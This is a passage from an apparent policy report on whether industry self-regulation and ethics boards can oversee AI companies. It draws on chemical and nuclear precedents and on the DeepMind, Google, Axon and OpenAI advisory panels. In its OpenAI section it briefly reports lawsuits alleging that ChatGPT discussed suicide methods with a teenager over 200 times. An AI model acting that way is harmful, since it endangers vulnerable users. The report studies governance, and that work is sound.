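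Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. After the program began, members cleaned up more slowly than non-members. That gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, but this check relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. These results suggest that the program did not make members improve faster. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise great progress that had little to do with the program.

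King and Lenox say membership may be a "smoke screen" because it makes careful and careless companies look alike to outsiders. They also point out that the companies were protecting their shared reputation, which a trade association can improve by changing public opinion instead of reducing pollution. This is effectively ethics washing, although they note that some companies may fail to follow a code they have adopted because they are naive.

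The program did better on accidents than on pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69% reduction. Comparing members with similar non-members gave an estimate of only 0.66, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. One possible explanation for the difference is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while emissions mostly harm the neighbors. If that is right, AI companies would be expected to be better at preventing failures that would hurt them first than harm to everyone else.

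King and Lenox suspected that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders". The program began requiring outside certification in 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no detectable average effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Outside checks may achieve little without serious penalties. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King says effective programs combine impartial checks with pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation.

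### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. INPO sets standards above the legal minimum and inspects each plant with teams that include staff from other companies. Every company with a license to run a commercial reactor has remained a member. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes Ho Nieh, who chairs the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), calling INPO's inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

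The United States has had no comparable nuclear accident since then. INPO's own chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* reports that the median plant could generate more than 93% of its maximum output over the year, a measure called the capability factor, and that radiation doses to workers are near their lowest ever. But the capability factor mainly measures reliability. And no group of American plants stayed outside INPO for comparison, so nobody can separate INPO's effect from the regulator's.

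INPO also suggests that oversight can work when companies choose their own overseers, since its board consists mostly of chief executives from the companies it inspects. Serious consequences for a bad result seem to matter more. James Ellis, who once ran INPO, attributes its effectiveness to numerical grades, pressure from other companies and the effect of its findings on insurance rates.

Federal nuclear liability law also makes the companies, in effect, each other's insurers, as the blogger Devanney explains, and a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. INPO is also backed by a regulator, the NRC, that can close a plant. According to King and Lenox, INPO has twice handed its findings to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one of the cases.

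This arrangement is now under strain. Dozens of companies, many of them started by technology entrepreneurs, want to build new kinds of reactor, and several are reluctant to join INPO. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a government pilot program was in INPO's program for reactor suppliers. The NRC plans fewer inspections, and Nieh has defended many of its changes by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. Successful self-regulation can therefore be used to justify weakening the public regulator that helped it succeed.

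### Which of these conditions AI companies share

Like nuclear companies, AI companies are exposed to one another's mistakes, since a catastrophe at one would probably bring public anger and strict laws down on them all. But they share only the damage to reputation, because no law makes one developer pay for another's accident. Concern for reputation alone did not make the chemical companies cleaner.

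AI companies also lack a common body that can penalize careless members, and a veto inside one company doesn't bind the others. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, gets much of its power over members from insurance. That may not work for AI, since Anthropic has warned investors that insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

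Government regulation of AI companies is weak, at least in the United States. Some laws require developers to disclose their safety practices, but no federal agency licenses AI models as the NRC licenses reactors. AI companies also compete more fiercely than the utilities that founded INPO, whose markets the government regulated. The oil industry is more like AI in this respect. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* lists antitrust law, trade secrets and more varied technology as obstacles to copying INPO's model in the oil industry, and all three also apply to AI.

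Measurement may be the hardest condition to meet. King and Lenox could show that Responsible Care was falling short only because federal law made every sizable plant report its toxic emissions, whether or not its owner belonged to the program. Nobody collects comparable figures on how dangerous each company's AI models are.

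## DeepMind's ethics board and its published health panel

Google agreed to set up an ethics and safety board when it bought DeepMind, a London company trying to build artificial general intelligence, in January 2014. Two years later DeepMind created a panel of independent reviewers for its work in health care. The ethics board reportedly had great formal power but worked in secret. Members of the health panel were free to tell the public what they learned, though they could only advise.

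### What Google agreed to

DeepMind's founders were Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Suleyman was the keenest of its leaders to press Google for a board, according to a review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's book about the company. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor, told The Guardian that Google's offer was not the best financially. He thought DeepMind took it partly because Google promised a "neutral" board to oversee its work, though he did not know the details of the negotiations. If he is right, the founders gave up money for the board, which suggests that they, if not necessarily Google, wanted more than a symbolic board.

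The announcement of the sale did not confirm that the board existed, and the public learned of it only through a leak to The Information, a technology news site. Within days, Lin and Selinger (2014) asked in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board* what DeepMind was so worried about. They could not tell whether the board was an ordinary precaution or a last attempt to save humanity.

The fullest account of the board's powers came five years later in *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's investigation for 1843 magazine. Hodson reported that the two companies had signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, a contract drawn up by senior London barristers, in the year before the sale. It gave the ethics board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist, so that Google could not simply take what might be the most valuable thing DeepMind ever made. On this account, the board's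 role went far beyond advising.

The evidence for this is thin. One anonymous source told Hodson that the contract gave DeepMind solid legal backing, and another said that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement, saying only that ethics oversight had been "a priority for us from the earliest days".

Even if the account is accurate, the arrangement had weaknesses. It applied only to AGI, so somebody would have to decide when a system counted as AGI, and Google could profit from anything short of that without consulting the board. Because the founders were members, the board was better suited to protecting DeepMind from Google than to protecting the public from DeepMind. Google also owned all of DeepMind's shares, so it could normally replace any directors who wanted to enforce the contract against it. The agreement would have been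 much stronger if somebody outside both companies could have enforced it.

Hodson thought Hassabis also had less formal ways to resist Google. Many researchers felt more loyalty to him than to the parent company, and Google would rather keep them at DeepMind than lose them to Facebook or Apple. DeepMind's scientific successes also gave Google good publicity when it badly needed some.

### What DeepMind told reporters

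The Guardian asked DeepMind and Google about the board several times in the three years after the sale and got one answer on the record, in January 2016, at a press conference about AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well," Hassabis said. He said that it was an internal board that discussed confidential matters, that its main purpose for now was to educate its members, and that nothing major enough to announce had happened.

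If Hassabis's account is accurate, the board had assembled by early 2016, but he did not say when, how often or with whom. A year later, the company would not confirm whether the board had officially met. A spokesperson said instead that DeepMind needed independent experts from outside AI, and that bringing them up to speed took a lot of time.

Suleyman was a little more forthcoming. Nature World News (2016) reported him as saying that the technology was decades away from posing the risks the board was meant to address. He also said Google was building a team of academics, policy researchers, economists and lawyers, though only three or four people were working on it. Asked what gave Google the right to choose the board's members without oversight, Suleyman said he had raised the same point with Google co-founder Larry Page.

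There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. A board that reviews unreleased research will see commercial secrets, and its members may speak more freely in private. If nobody knows who they are, campaigners, investors and journalists can't lobby them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also defended the board's silence, telling The Guardian that because it dealt with long-term issues, doing the job well was probably more important than doing it quickly. That is a good argument for patience, but a board can publish its members' names without rushing its work.

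Most arguments for secrecy apply to a board's discussions rather than its membership. Only the worry about lobbying supports hiding names, and judges and regulators face the same pressure even though their names are public. Lucid.AI, a small Texan company, named all six members of its ethics board. When outsiders don't know who the members are, they can't check whether those members own shares in the company or work for it, or ask a member who resigns why they left. At DeepMind, outsiders could not even tell whether the board was doing anything.

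### The health panel

DeepMind handled its work with British hospitals differently. In February 2016 it launched a unit called DeepMind Health and announced a panel of independent reviewers. The first annual report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) named all nine members. They included Richard Horton, the editor of the medical journal The Lancet, and Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament, whom the others elected chair.

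Suleyman picked the health panel's members himself. None had worked with him before, and he said he wanted people who "could be angry and critical". They were unpaid and signed a short pledge instead of a non-disclosure agreement, although Suleyman admitted that the company's lawyers took some convincing. DeepMind gave them a budget of £50,000 a year to run a secretariat and hire experts without its approval. They spent £59,315 in the first year, and DeepMind covered the difference. It required only an annual report from them.

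The panel used this money to check things that its members could not judge themselves. It hired a security company, which spent two weeks testing DeepMind's systems and visited its data center. The testers found 11 weaknesses, ten minor and one of medium severity. The panel published their reports in full. It also published a register of its members' interests, including the kind of information about shares and employers that was missing for the ethics board.

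The hardest matter before the panel was a transfer of patient data that took place before the panel existed. In late 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital group, sent DeepMind identifiable records of 1.6 million patients to test Streams, an app that alerts doctors to signs of kidney injury. New Scientist criticized the arrangement in April 2016, and Britain's data protection regulator investigated. The panel commissioned its own legal opinion, which concluded that DeepMind had only processed the data on the hospital's behalf, so any breach of data protection law was the hospital's responsibility.

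The regulator ruled in July 2017 that the Royal Free had broken the law, which was consistent with the panel's legal advice. But the panel had judged DeepMind rather mildly. Its only formal concern about the episode was that the original agreement lacked clarity, which it noted DeepMind had since corrected. DeepMind was harder on itself after the ruling. It said it had underestimated the rules on patient data and thought too little about its accountability to patients: "We got that wrong and we need to do better." The panel may have been mild because it lacked the right expertise. Quartz reported that none of its members specialized in data protection, and that the head of a professional body for data protection officers wanted DeepMind to appoint someone who did.

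Mike Bracken, a panel member, quit in December 2017 because he feared that the panel was closer to window-dressing than to real oversight, according to several people who spoke to Hodson. He had asked Suleyman to give members powers like those of a company's non-executive directors, and Suleyman reportedly scoffed. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this. Huppert argued that the panel delivered "more radical governance" than Bracken had expected, because its members could speak openly and owed no duty of confidentiality. Both had a point, since panel members could criticise DeepMind publicly, which directors usually cannot do, but lacked a director's vote on company decisions.

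The panel became slightly less independent in its second year. Its first report had called unpaid work unsustainable and recommended paying members, along with setting fixed terms and choosing members more independently. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) reported that members would now receive £6,157 a year, while DeepMind's head of applied AI would keep the final say over new appointments. Members also agreed to give DeepMind at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report, so that it could respond. A determined critic could still speak out under these terms, but DeepMind now both chose and paid the reviewers.

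### How the panel ended

In their second report, published in June 2018, the reviewers asked whether DeepMind Health could resist if Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind, told it to do something it had promised not to do. They also asked how much a new chief executive could undo. Existing law and contracts would still apply, but many of DeepMind's commitments went beyond them. The reviewers recommended that DeepMind find ways to make these commitments survive a change of leadership or a decision by its owners.

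Five months later the owners made such a decision. *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) announced on November 13 that the Streams team would join Google, and presented the move as a way to reach many more patients. Hodson cites documents showing that the hospitals using Streams had three days' notice. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". DeepMind maintained that the move did not break this promise, that contracts would pass to Google only if the hospitals agreed, and that Google could not use the data for its other products.

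The panel ended with the move. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it had been designed for a British unit and was "unlikely to be the right structure in the future", now that Streams was part of a global effort. A global effort might call for a larger panel or one with foreign members, but it is a poor reason to have none. Medical Device Network reported that Google had announced no plans for a similar panel, or for publishing its hospital contracts as DeepMind had done. Google announced an outside council in 2019, but it was for the company's AI work in general.

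In *A New model for oversight of technology companies?*, his later review of the experiment, Huppert calls the case for stronger legislation very strong and asks how anybody can be sure that a benevolent leadership will stay benevolent. He also thinks that law is a blunt instrument, limited in what it can achieve.

The table compares the two bodies. The entries on the ethics board's membership and power rest on Hodson's anonymous sources.

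| | Ethics board, agreed in 2014 | Health panel, 2016 to 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | DeepMind would not name the members, who reportedly included its three founders | Suleyman chose the first nine members, and DeepMind published their names |
| Power | Reportedly controlled any future AGI | Could advise and publish |
| Access | Unknown | Broad access to the unit's work, including unredacted contracts, and money for outside experts |
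| Publication | Nothing | Two annual reports, the experts' findings and a register of interests |
| Abolition | Terms unknown | The company could end it by moving the unit |

The health panel was better designed than the ethics board to inform the public. We know about its mild verdict, its missing expertise and Bracken's complaint largely because DeepMind published so much about it and let its members talk. The ethics board may have had worse faults that nobody could report. Yet publicity did not protect the panel. Its reports could embarrass DeepMind, but the panel had no power over Alphabet, which made the decision that mattered.

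### The attempt at legal independence

DeepMind also tried to involve outsiders in 2017, when it set up a research unit called DeepMind Ethics and Society and named the fellows who would advise it. The fellows could question what DeepMind was doing, but their advisory role did not let them decide what the company built.

Its managers, meanwhile, spent years negotiating with Google for a much stronger safeguard, an independent legal structure to protect their most sensitive research. In late April 2021 DeepMind told its staff that Google had called off the talks, according to a Wall Street Journal story quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. The managers had proposed several options, including a partial spinout and a legal form that nonprofits use (Singh, 2021, *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*).

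Singh reports that Google's alternative was to have an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives review DeepMind's work. This nearly reversed the arrangement that Hodson's sources described, in which DeepMind's founders sat on a board that could keep Google from controlling AGI.

The long negotiations also cast some doubt on how much the 2014 agreement was worth. If it gave DeepMind firm control of its most important technology, the managers had less reason to spend years asking for a new structure. They may have wanted protection for research short of AGI, which the agreement did not cover. Or they may have realized that a contract with their own parent company would be hard to enforce. Either way, Google could refuse the request because it owned DeepMind. The founders' best chance to demand a separate structure was in 2013, when they could still sell to another company.

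DeepMind became more central to Google in April 2023, when Google merged it with Google Brain, the company's other main AI research group, to avoid falling behind competitors, as Alba and Love (2023) report in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*. The merged unit, Google DeepMind, now relies on internal councils to review its models.

Hassabis's personal influence was probably the most durable of DeepMind's protections, because Google needed him and the researchers who followed him. But it depended on his position, and in August 2026 he stepped down as chief executive to become the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). He may still influence Alphabet, but he no longer runs the lab he tried to make independent.

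## Outside advisory panels at Google, Axon and OpenAI

In March 2019, four months after saying it would absorb DeepMind's health team, Google announced its own outside advisory council. It dissolved the council nine days later. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, took much of its ethics board's advice until most of the members resigned together in 2022. OpenAI set up a council of experts on mental health and child development in 2025, then continued with a product that every member reportedly opposed. None of these panels could stop a product, but some of their advice changed what the companies built.

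### Google's council

Google wanted its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to consider hard questions that came up under its AI Principles, an ethical charter the company had published in June 2018. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, gave facial recognition and fairness in machine learning as examples in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019). Google planned to hold four council meetings in 2019, starting in April, and to publish a summary of the discussions.

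Five of the eight members were academics, including the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti and the philosopher Luciano Floridi. The others were William Burns, a former American diplomat; Dyan Gibbens, who ran a start-up that worked on drones for the energy and defense industries; and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

Google's staff objected most strongly to James. On April 1 thousands of them circulated a petition for her removal, according to *Google pulls plug on AI, tech advisory board* (Becker's Hospital Review). Their letter called her views "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant", as quoted in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). Gibbens's presence revived an older worry about military uses of AI, AFP reported in *Google disbands artificial intelligence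 ethics board* (2019). Acquisti pulled out within a week, saying the council was not the "right forum" for such questions, according to Mobile World Live.

On April 4 Google added a note to its announcement saying that the council could not work as intended "in the current environment". It said it was ending the council and would look for other ways to get outside opinions. There is no sign that the members had met or advised on anything.

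Google had a reasonable case for inviting James. Its products serve people of every political view, and a council of like-minded academics might miss objections that millions of users would have. But unfair treatment by algorithms was one of the council's main subjects, and people who feared it would struggle to trust an adviser they thought was hostile to them. Walker had also said that members spoke for themselves, not their institutions, which made it harder to defend James as a voice for conservatives.

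The council's main weakness was that Google had given it no stated power, and removing James would not have fixed that. Walker did not promise to consult the council before product launches, show it unreleased work, or explain any decision to reject its advice. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier later set out questions of this kind for anyone designing an ethics board. Google had settled little except the members and the number of meetings, so critics argued about the members. If Google had given the council a definite job, such as reviewing each facial recognition product before its sale, it could have defended each member by explaining what that person brought to the job.

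The employees who petitioned Google had no formal role in overseeing AI either, but the company dissolved the council within days of their petition. Google depended on their work, which gave them more influence than it had ever offered the council.

### Axon's AI ethics board

Axon's board had a clearer role. It advised on the ethics of Axon's products, and the company had committed to consulting it. The members were academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023).

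Nine members of Axon's ethics board later recalled in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that they had an "unparalleled view" of what makers of police technology were selling and, more importantly, of what those companies were "thinking about producing in the future". They could share some of this with the public and with legislators, who would otherwise have learned of a product only when the police began to use it.

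The board's best-known success came in 2019, when Axon followed its advice and announced that it would not put facial recognition on its body cameras. Such a camera could check every face an officer passed against a database, and a false match could lead to a wrongful arrest. Axon also gave way when the board objected to software that collected data from social media, according to the Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones*. The nine members also credit the board with getting Axon to promote legislation to control license plate readers and to create a coalition of community leaders to comment on its products.

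These are mostly the members' own claims about their influence, and they concede that Axon rejected other advice. But they made the claims while resigning in protest, when they had little reason to flatter the company.

The board then spent more than a year on Project ION, a plan for drones that carry Tasers. Axon proposed a small pilot in which the police would use such a drone only where it might spare an officer from firing a gun. Someone the police would otherwise have shot might then survive, but officers who can use force from a safe distance might use it more often. In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against the pilot. Because Axon was free to go ahead anyway, the members also specified the controls a responsible pilot would need and began writing a public report.

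On June 2, days after a mass shooting at an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a far larger plan to station Taser drones permanently in schools and other public places, surround those places with cameras that streamed live video, and launch the drones when AI surveillance detected an attack. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, compared the drones to fire sprinklers. The board had warned Axon for years against constant real-time surveillance. It had never evaluated using the drones in schools, the resigning members later wrote in their report, the Policing Project's *ION Takeaways*.

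Before the announcement, members had pleaded with Axon to pull back, and many thought the company was exploiting the shooting. Smith rejected this charge. In an Associated Press interview cited in MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022), he argued that the drones might save lives and that the public needed to discuss them. But the board was already writing a public report, which could have started the same discussion and included the objections.

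Nine members resigned on June 6, but sources differ on how many stayed. *Axon Ethics Board members resign after company announces plans* (Henriquez, 2022) and *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (Government Fleet, 2022) both put the board at 13 members, while the resigning members wrote in their own report that nine of 12 left. The figure of 12 is more convincing because it comes from people who sat on the board and matches the 8–4 vote. A thirteenth member may not have voted or may have left earlier.

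If the board had 12 members and all of them voted, at least one of the nine who resigned had voted for the pilot, and so was willing to try armed drones under strict conditions but not to accept Axon announcing a different plan without asking the board.

Smith said that Axon was "pausing work on this project" to consult more widely, Futurism reported. The resignations were probably not the only reason for the pause. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also thanked the people who had complained on social media, though EFF (2022) disclosed that one of the nine who resigned was on its staff. Axon was still pushing for weaponized drones when the former members published their report, and by September 2023 it had bought a maker of military drones, according to The Markup.

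### OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI

OpenAI had a pressing reason to seek advice on mental health. By March 2026 it faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. In one, the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who took his own life in April 2025, alleges that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him more than 200 times.

OpenAI first described its council in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025). The members would help to define and measure well-being, set priorities and design safeguards. They would advise on products, research and policy, but OpenAI made clear that it would make the decisions, saying it "remains accountable for the choices we make".

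On October 14, OpenAI named the council's eight members, mostly researchers who study how technology affects mental health or child development. None specialized in preventing suicide, as Ars Technica noted in its headline, *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*. That was an odd gap, given the lawsuits, though OpenAI could reply that it also consulted a separate network of more than 250 physicians, some of them psychiatrists.

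According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the members met the teams they would advise at an opening session in early October, and OpenAI planned regular check-ins and recurring meetings afterward. Neither announcement promised them access to internal test results or the right to publish their advice. They therefore had weaker guarantees than DeepMind's health panel, which could see unredacted contracts and issue its own reports.

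Before the council formally began, OpenAI consulted some members individually about parental controls for ChatGPT. It asked which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager seemed to be in distress. OpenAI says their answers shaped the tone of the messages to parents.

Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults. He had not warned his staff. OpenAI briefed the council on this "adult mode" in January 2026, and all eight members objected, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* and Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would gain access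 to it. One member, thinking of users who had died by suicide after growing attached to ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council that it intended to go ahead.

Altman argued that OpenAI should treat adults like adults and was "not the elected moral police of the world". This is a fair point about adults, because mental health experts can estimate how many people a product might harm, but that alone doesn't settle how much risk adults may choose to take. His argument doesn't answer the objection about minors, which the company's own tests supported. At one point, its age-estimation software mistook about 12% of minors for adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate could have let about 12 million of them into erotic chats.

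OpenAI delayed the launch of adult mode twice, then confirmed on March 26 that it had put it on hold indefinitely, as AFP reported in *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). The council was one possible cause, and The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes three others. Engineers found that models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios, which were hard to filter out. Some employees thought the project had nothing to do with OpenAI's mission. Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside", and The Next Web suspects that this was the decisive objection.

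The timing supports that view, since OpenAI kept working on adult mode after its advisers had unanimously opposed it and stopped only after the other problems had accumulated. The council may still have affected how the company justified stopping. OpenAI said it would first study the long-term effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment, one of the members' two main concerns.

The council had an easier time with Trusted Contact, a feature that lets adults name someone for OpenAI to notify if they may need support. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) says that the company worked closely with council members on the feature, and OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* credits the council again at the launch in May. But in September, Chatterjee (2026) reported in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that someone in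 crisis might struggle to set it up, which would make the council's advice on building it much less useful.

By June 2026 OpenAI's page about the council listed six members, with no explanation for the absence of the other two. One of the two was Andrew Przybylski, who studies human behavior and technology. They may have left for reasons unrelated to adult mode. The council still appears to be in place in late 2026, though the latest public sign of its work is the launch of Trusted Contact.

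Even without adult mode, OpenAI also still has to tell minors from adults. In August it launched a version of ChatGPT with stronger protections for teenagers, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. OpenAI automatically moves users to this version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. A teenager who claims to be an adult therefore gets the protections only if the estimate is right.

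### Why companies took some advice and not the rest

One possible explanation is that companies listen to advisers whose reputations they need. An early case was Lucid.AI, which named the members of its ethics board while DeepMind kept its own board's members secret. Few people had heard of Lucid.AI, so it probably gained more from its advisers' reputations than a famous company would have. In September 2026 OpenAI sought credibility from mathematicians. After one of its models had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, it announced an independent group to guide how it reviews and communicates such results, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*.

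Companies create panels partly because they need outside experts' names, but that need is a poor guide to which advice they take. Axon needed the support of civil liberties experts at least as much for armed drones in 2022 as for body cameras in 2019. OpenAI badly needed mental health experts while it was fighting lawsuits over suicides, yet it overrode all eight of them in January. Google also needed its advisers' names, until two of the advisers became an embarrassment.

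A second explanation is that advice influences a decision when the company asks for it early. The table lists the five decisions with the clearest timing and outcome.

| Decision | When the company consulted its advisers | Their advice | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axon: facial recognition on body cameras, 2019 | Before adding it | Do not add it | Followed the advice |
| Axon: small pilot of Taser drones, 2022 | Before starting it, with over a year for discussion | Do not proceed, by 8–4 | Announced a much larger plan |
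| Axon: Taser drones in schools, 2022 | Never formally | Pull back | Announced the plan, then paused it after a public outcry |
| OpenAI: parental controls, 2025 | During the design | Which controls to build first, and how to alert parents | Used at least the advice on tone |
| OpenAI: adult mode, 2025 to 2026 | Three months after announcing it | Unanimous objections | Carried on, then shelved it about two months later |

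Early consultation explains when companies follow advice better than their need for advisers' names does. Axon and OpenAI both followed advice they had sought before committing themselves, and both initially ignored their advisers about products their chief executives had already announced. Timing would matter because a company can drop an idea before an announcement without anyone outside knowing, but afterwards it has to retreat in public and the chief executive who made the promise has to admit a mistake.

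Axon's pilot of Taser drones suggests that early consultation is not enough when a chief executive badly wants the product. Axon gave its board more than a year to consider the pilot, and the board clearly opposed it. The company then did something the board was bound to like even less.

How much a company stood to lose by agreeing may explain more than either theory. Axon had not yet added facial recognition to its cameras, so giving it up did not mean withdrawing something customers relied on. OpenAI already intended to build parental controls and asked its experts only how to do it. But Altman expected adult mode to increase growth and revenue, and the experts were telling him not to build it at all. Companies also seem more likely to ask early when they expect to like the answer, which would make early consultation look more effective than it is. Five decisions at two companies are too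 few to separate these explanations, but they suggest that a panel's successes should count for less when the company had little to lose.

### Resignation as a panel's only sanction

Advisers who have no vote can still resign, which withdraws the endorsement the company gained by naming them. A resignation hurts the company most when the adviser is well known, explains the decision publicly and leaves with others. Mike Bracken's departure from DeepMind's health panel in 2017 met few of these conditions, and the panel carried on without him. Acquisti's withdrawal from Google's council added to a protest that was already under way. Nine members of Axon's panel resigned on the same day with a joint statement, and the company paused its project.

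The threat of resignation can also restrain a company, but only if the company believes it. Members of Axon's advisory board had stayed on earlier occasions when the company rejected their advice. That was sensible if they hoped to win the next argument, but it may have led Axon to believe it could overrule them without losing them. Members could avoid this by telling the company in advance what would make them resign. For Axon's advisory board, an obvious condition would have been the launch of any weapon it had not reviewed.

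The public learned of the OpenAI council's opposition to adult mode because somebody told The Wall Street Journal. The council's members did not resign together over it. A leak can embarrass a company while leaving its critics in place, which is an advantage over resigning. But executives who suspect their advisers of leaking will probably show them less next time, and a council with no guaranteed access cannot insist on seeing more.

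When advisers resign, a panel also loses the members most willing to object. If all eight opponents of Axon's pilot were among the nine who left, the three who stayed on the 12-member board had all voted for it. The nine published what they already knew, but they no longer had inside knowledge of what Axon planned to build, so when the company bought a drone maker they were in much the same position as any other critic.

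## The design choices behind an ethics board

Google, Axon and OpenAI could ignore the panels they set up. A company that wanted a stronger panel would have to give up some control and settle details that Google left open. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, group those details into five questions: what the board is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it decides, and what resources it has. They judge each answer by how much it would reduce large-scale harm from accidents and misuse.

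### The five questions

An ethics board could advise the directors on strategy, oversee the release of models, help assess particular risks, review the company's risk management as a whole, interpret its ethical principles, or hear from whistleblowers. Schuett and colleagues consider the release decision one of the most important points to intervene, because the company can still fix or withhold the model. A board might insist, for example, that customers use a model only through the company's servers, so that the company can cut off anyone who misuses it. The researchers are less sure about risk assessment. The board might catch a danger others missed, but the company's own teams may test less thoroughly if they expect the board to do it. The researchers think protecting whistleblowers seems very promising, but warn that a board could easily make things worse.

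An ethics board can be internal or external to the company. Members of an internal board know how the company works and whom to ask, but they have careers to protect, and executives can dissolve the board. An external board can object more freely and hold the company to a contract, which is why Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept one. Their main example is Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what Facebook and Instagram may show. Meta funds a trust, which funds a separate company that contracts with the board's members. In 2023 it was the only ethics board they knew of that could make binding decisions. But Meta loses little when the board overrules it on a single post, while an AI developer could lose a lot of revenue if a board held back its newest model.

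Schuett and colleagues' main concern about membership is the first appointments, which can ruin a board, as Google's did. They suggest that a special committee make these appointments and that the board then choose its own new members, so that the company cannot gradually change the board's direction. Removing a member should require a large majority and a serious reason, which cannot be how the member voted. The boards they list range from 8 members at Google to 22 at Meta. A large board can handle more cases but finds it harder to agree, while in a small one a single conflict of interest matters more. Axon's board had two official meetings a year, and its members received $5,000 annually plus $5,000 per meeting. Meta reportedly pays its board members six-figure salaries for part-time work.

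Voting rules affect how easily a board can act. Suppose a board has nine members, a quorum of five, and decides by a majority of those present. If only five attend, three can decide for the whole board. If the rule is a majority of all members, five must agree, and every absence makes a decision harder. Schuett and colleagues warn that high thresholds bias a board towards inaction. Whether inaction is cautious depends on the default. Deadlock blocks a model's release if the company needs the board's approval, but allows it if the company may proceed unless the board objects.

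Slow procedures can have a similar effect. Meta's board gives members eight weeks' notice of in-person meetings, though it can meet remotely at two days' notice. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) puts the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so eight weeks' notice would take up about half of it.

Finally, a board needs money, information and sometimes outside expertise. A company that pays its board directly can threaten to stop paying, so Meta funds the trust several years in advance. Managers can also withhold information, delay it or hide it in long documents. Employees who complain may err in the other direction, so Schuett and colleagues advise boards to compare several sources. They doubt that a board would gain much from commissioning its own audits, because a company open to outside audits would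 probably commission them itself.

They also concede that other parts of a company could do everything an ethics board does. They defend the duplication as an extra layer of protection when the stakes are high. The defense is fair if the layers fail for different reasons, but an ethics board that relies on the same managers' reports as the directors will probably miss the same problems.

### How one choice limits another

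Declaring an ethics board's decisions binding is not enough to make them so. An internal board has almost no way to enforce its decisions. An external board can rely on a contract, but the usual penalty for breaking one is money. In the earlier example of two rival developers, waiting for a safety fix cost one of them $300 million in sales, so it would rather pay any smaller penalty than wait. A right in the company's charter, or attached to special shares like those of Anthropic's trust, is harder for the company to escape by paying because a court can usually enforce it.

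More independent boards tend to have less access to the company, and outsiders take longer to learn how it works. Schuett and colleagues suggest that some members sit in on project meetings. This would help, but members who spend months with a team may start to share its enthusiasm for the product.

The board's responsibilities also determine much of its budget. Reviewing every major model takes far more than two meetings a year. People who give that much time need proper pay, which gives the company influence over them unless somebody else controls the money.

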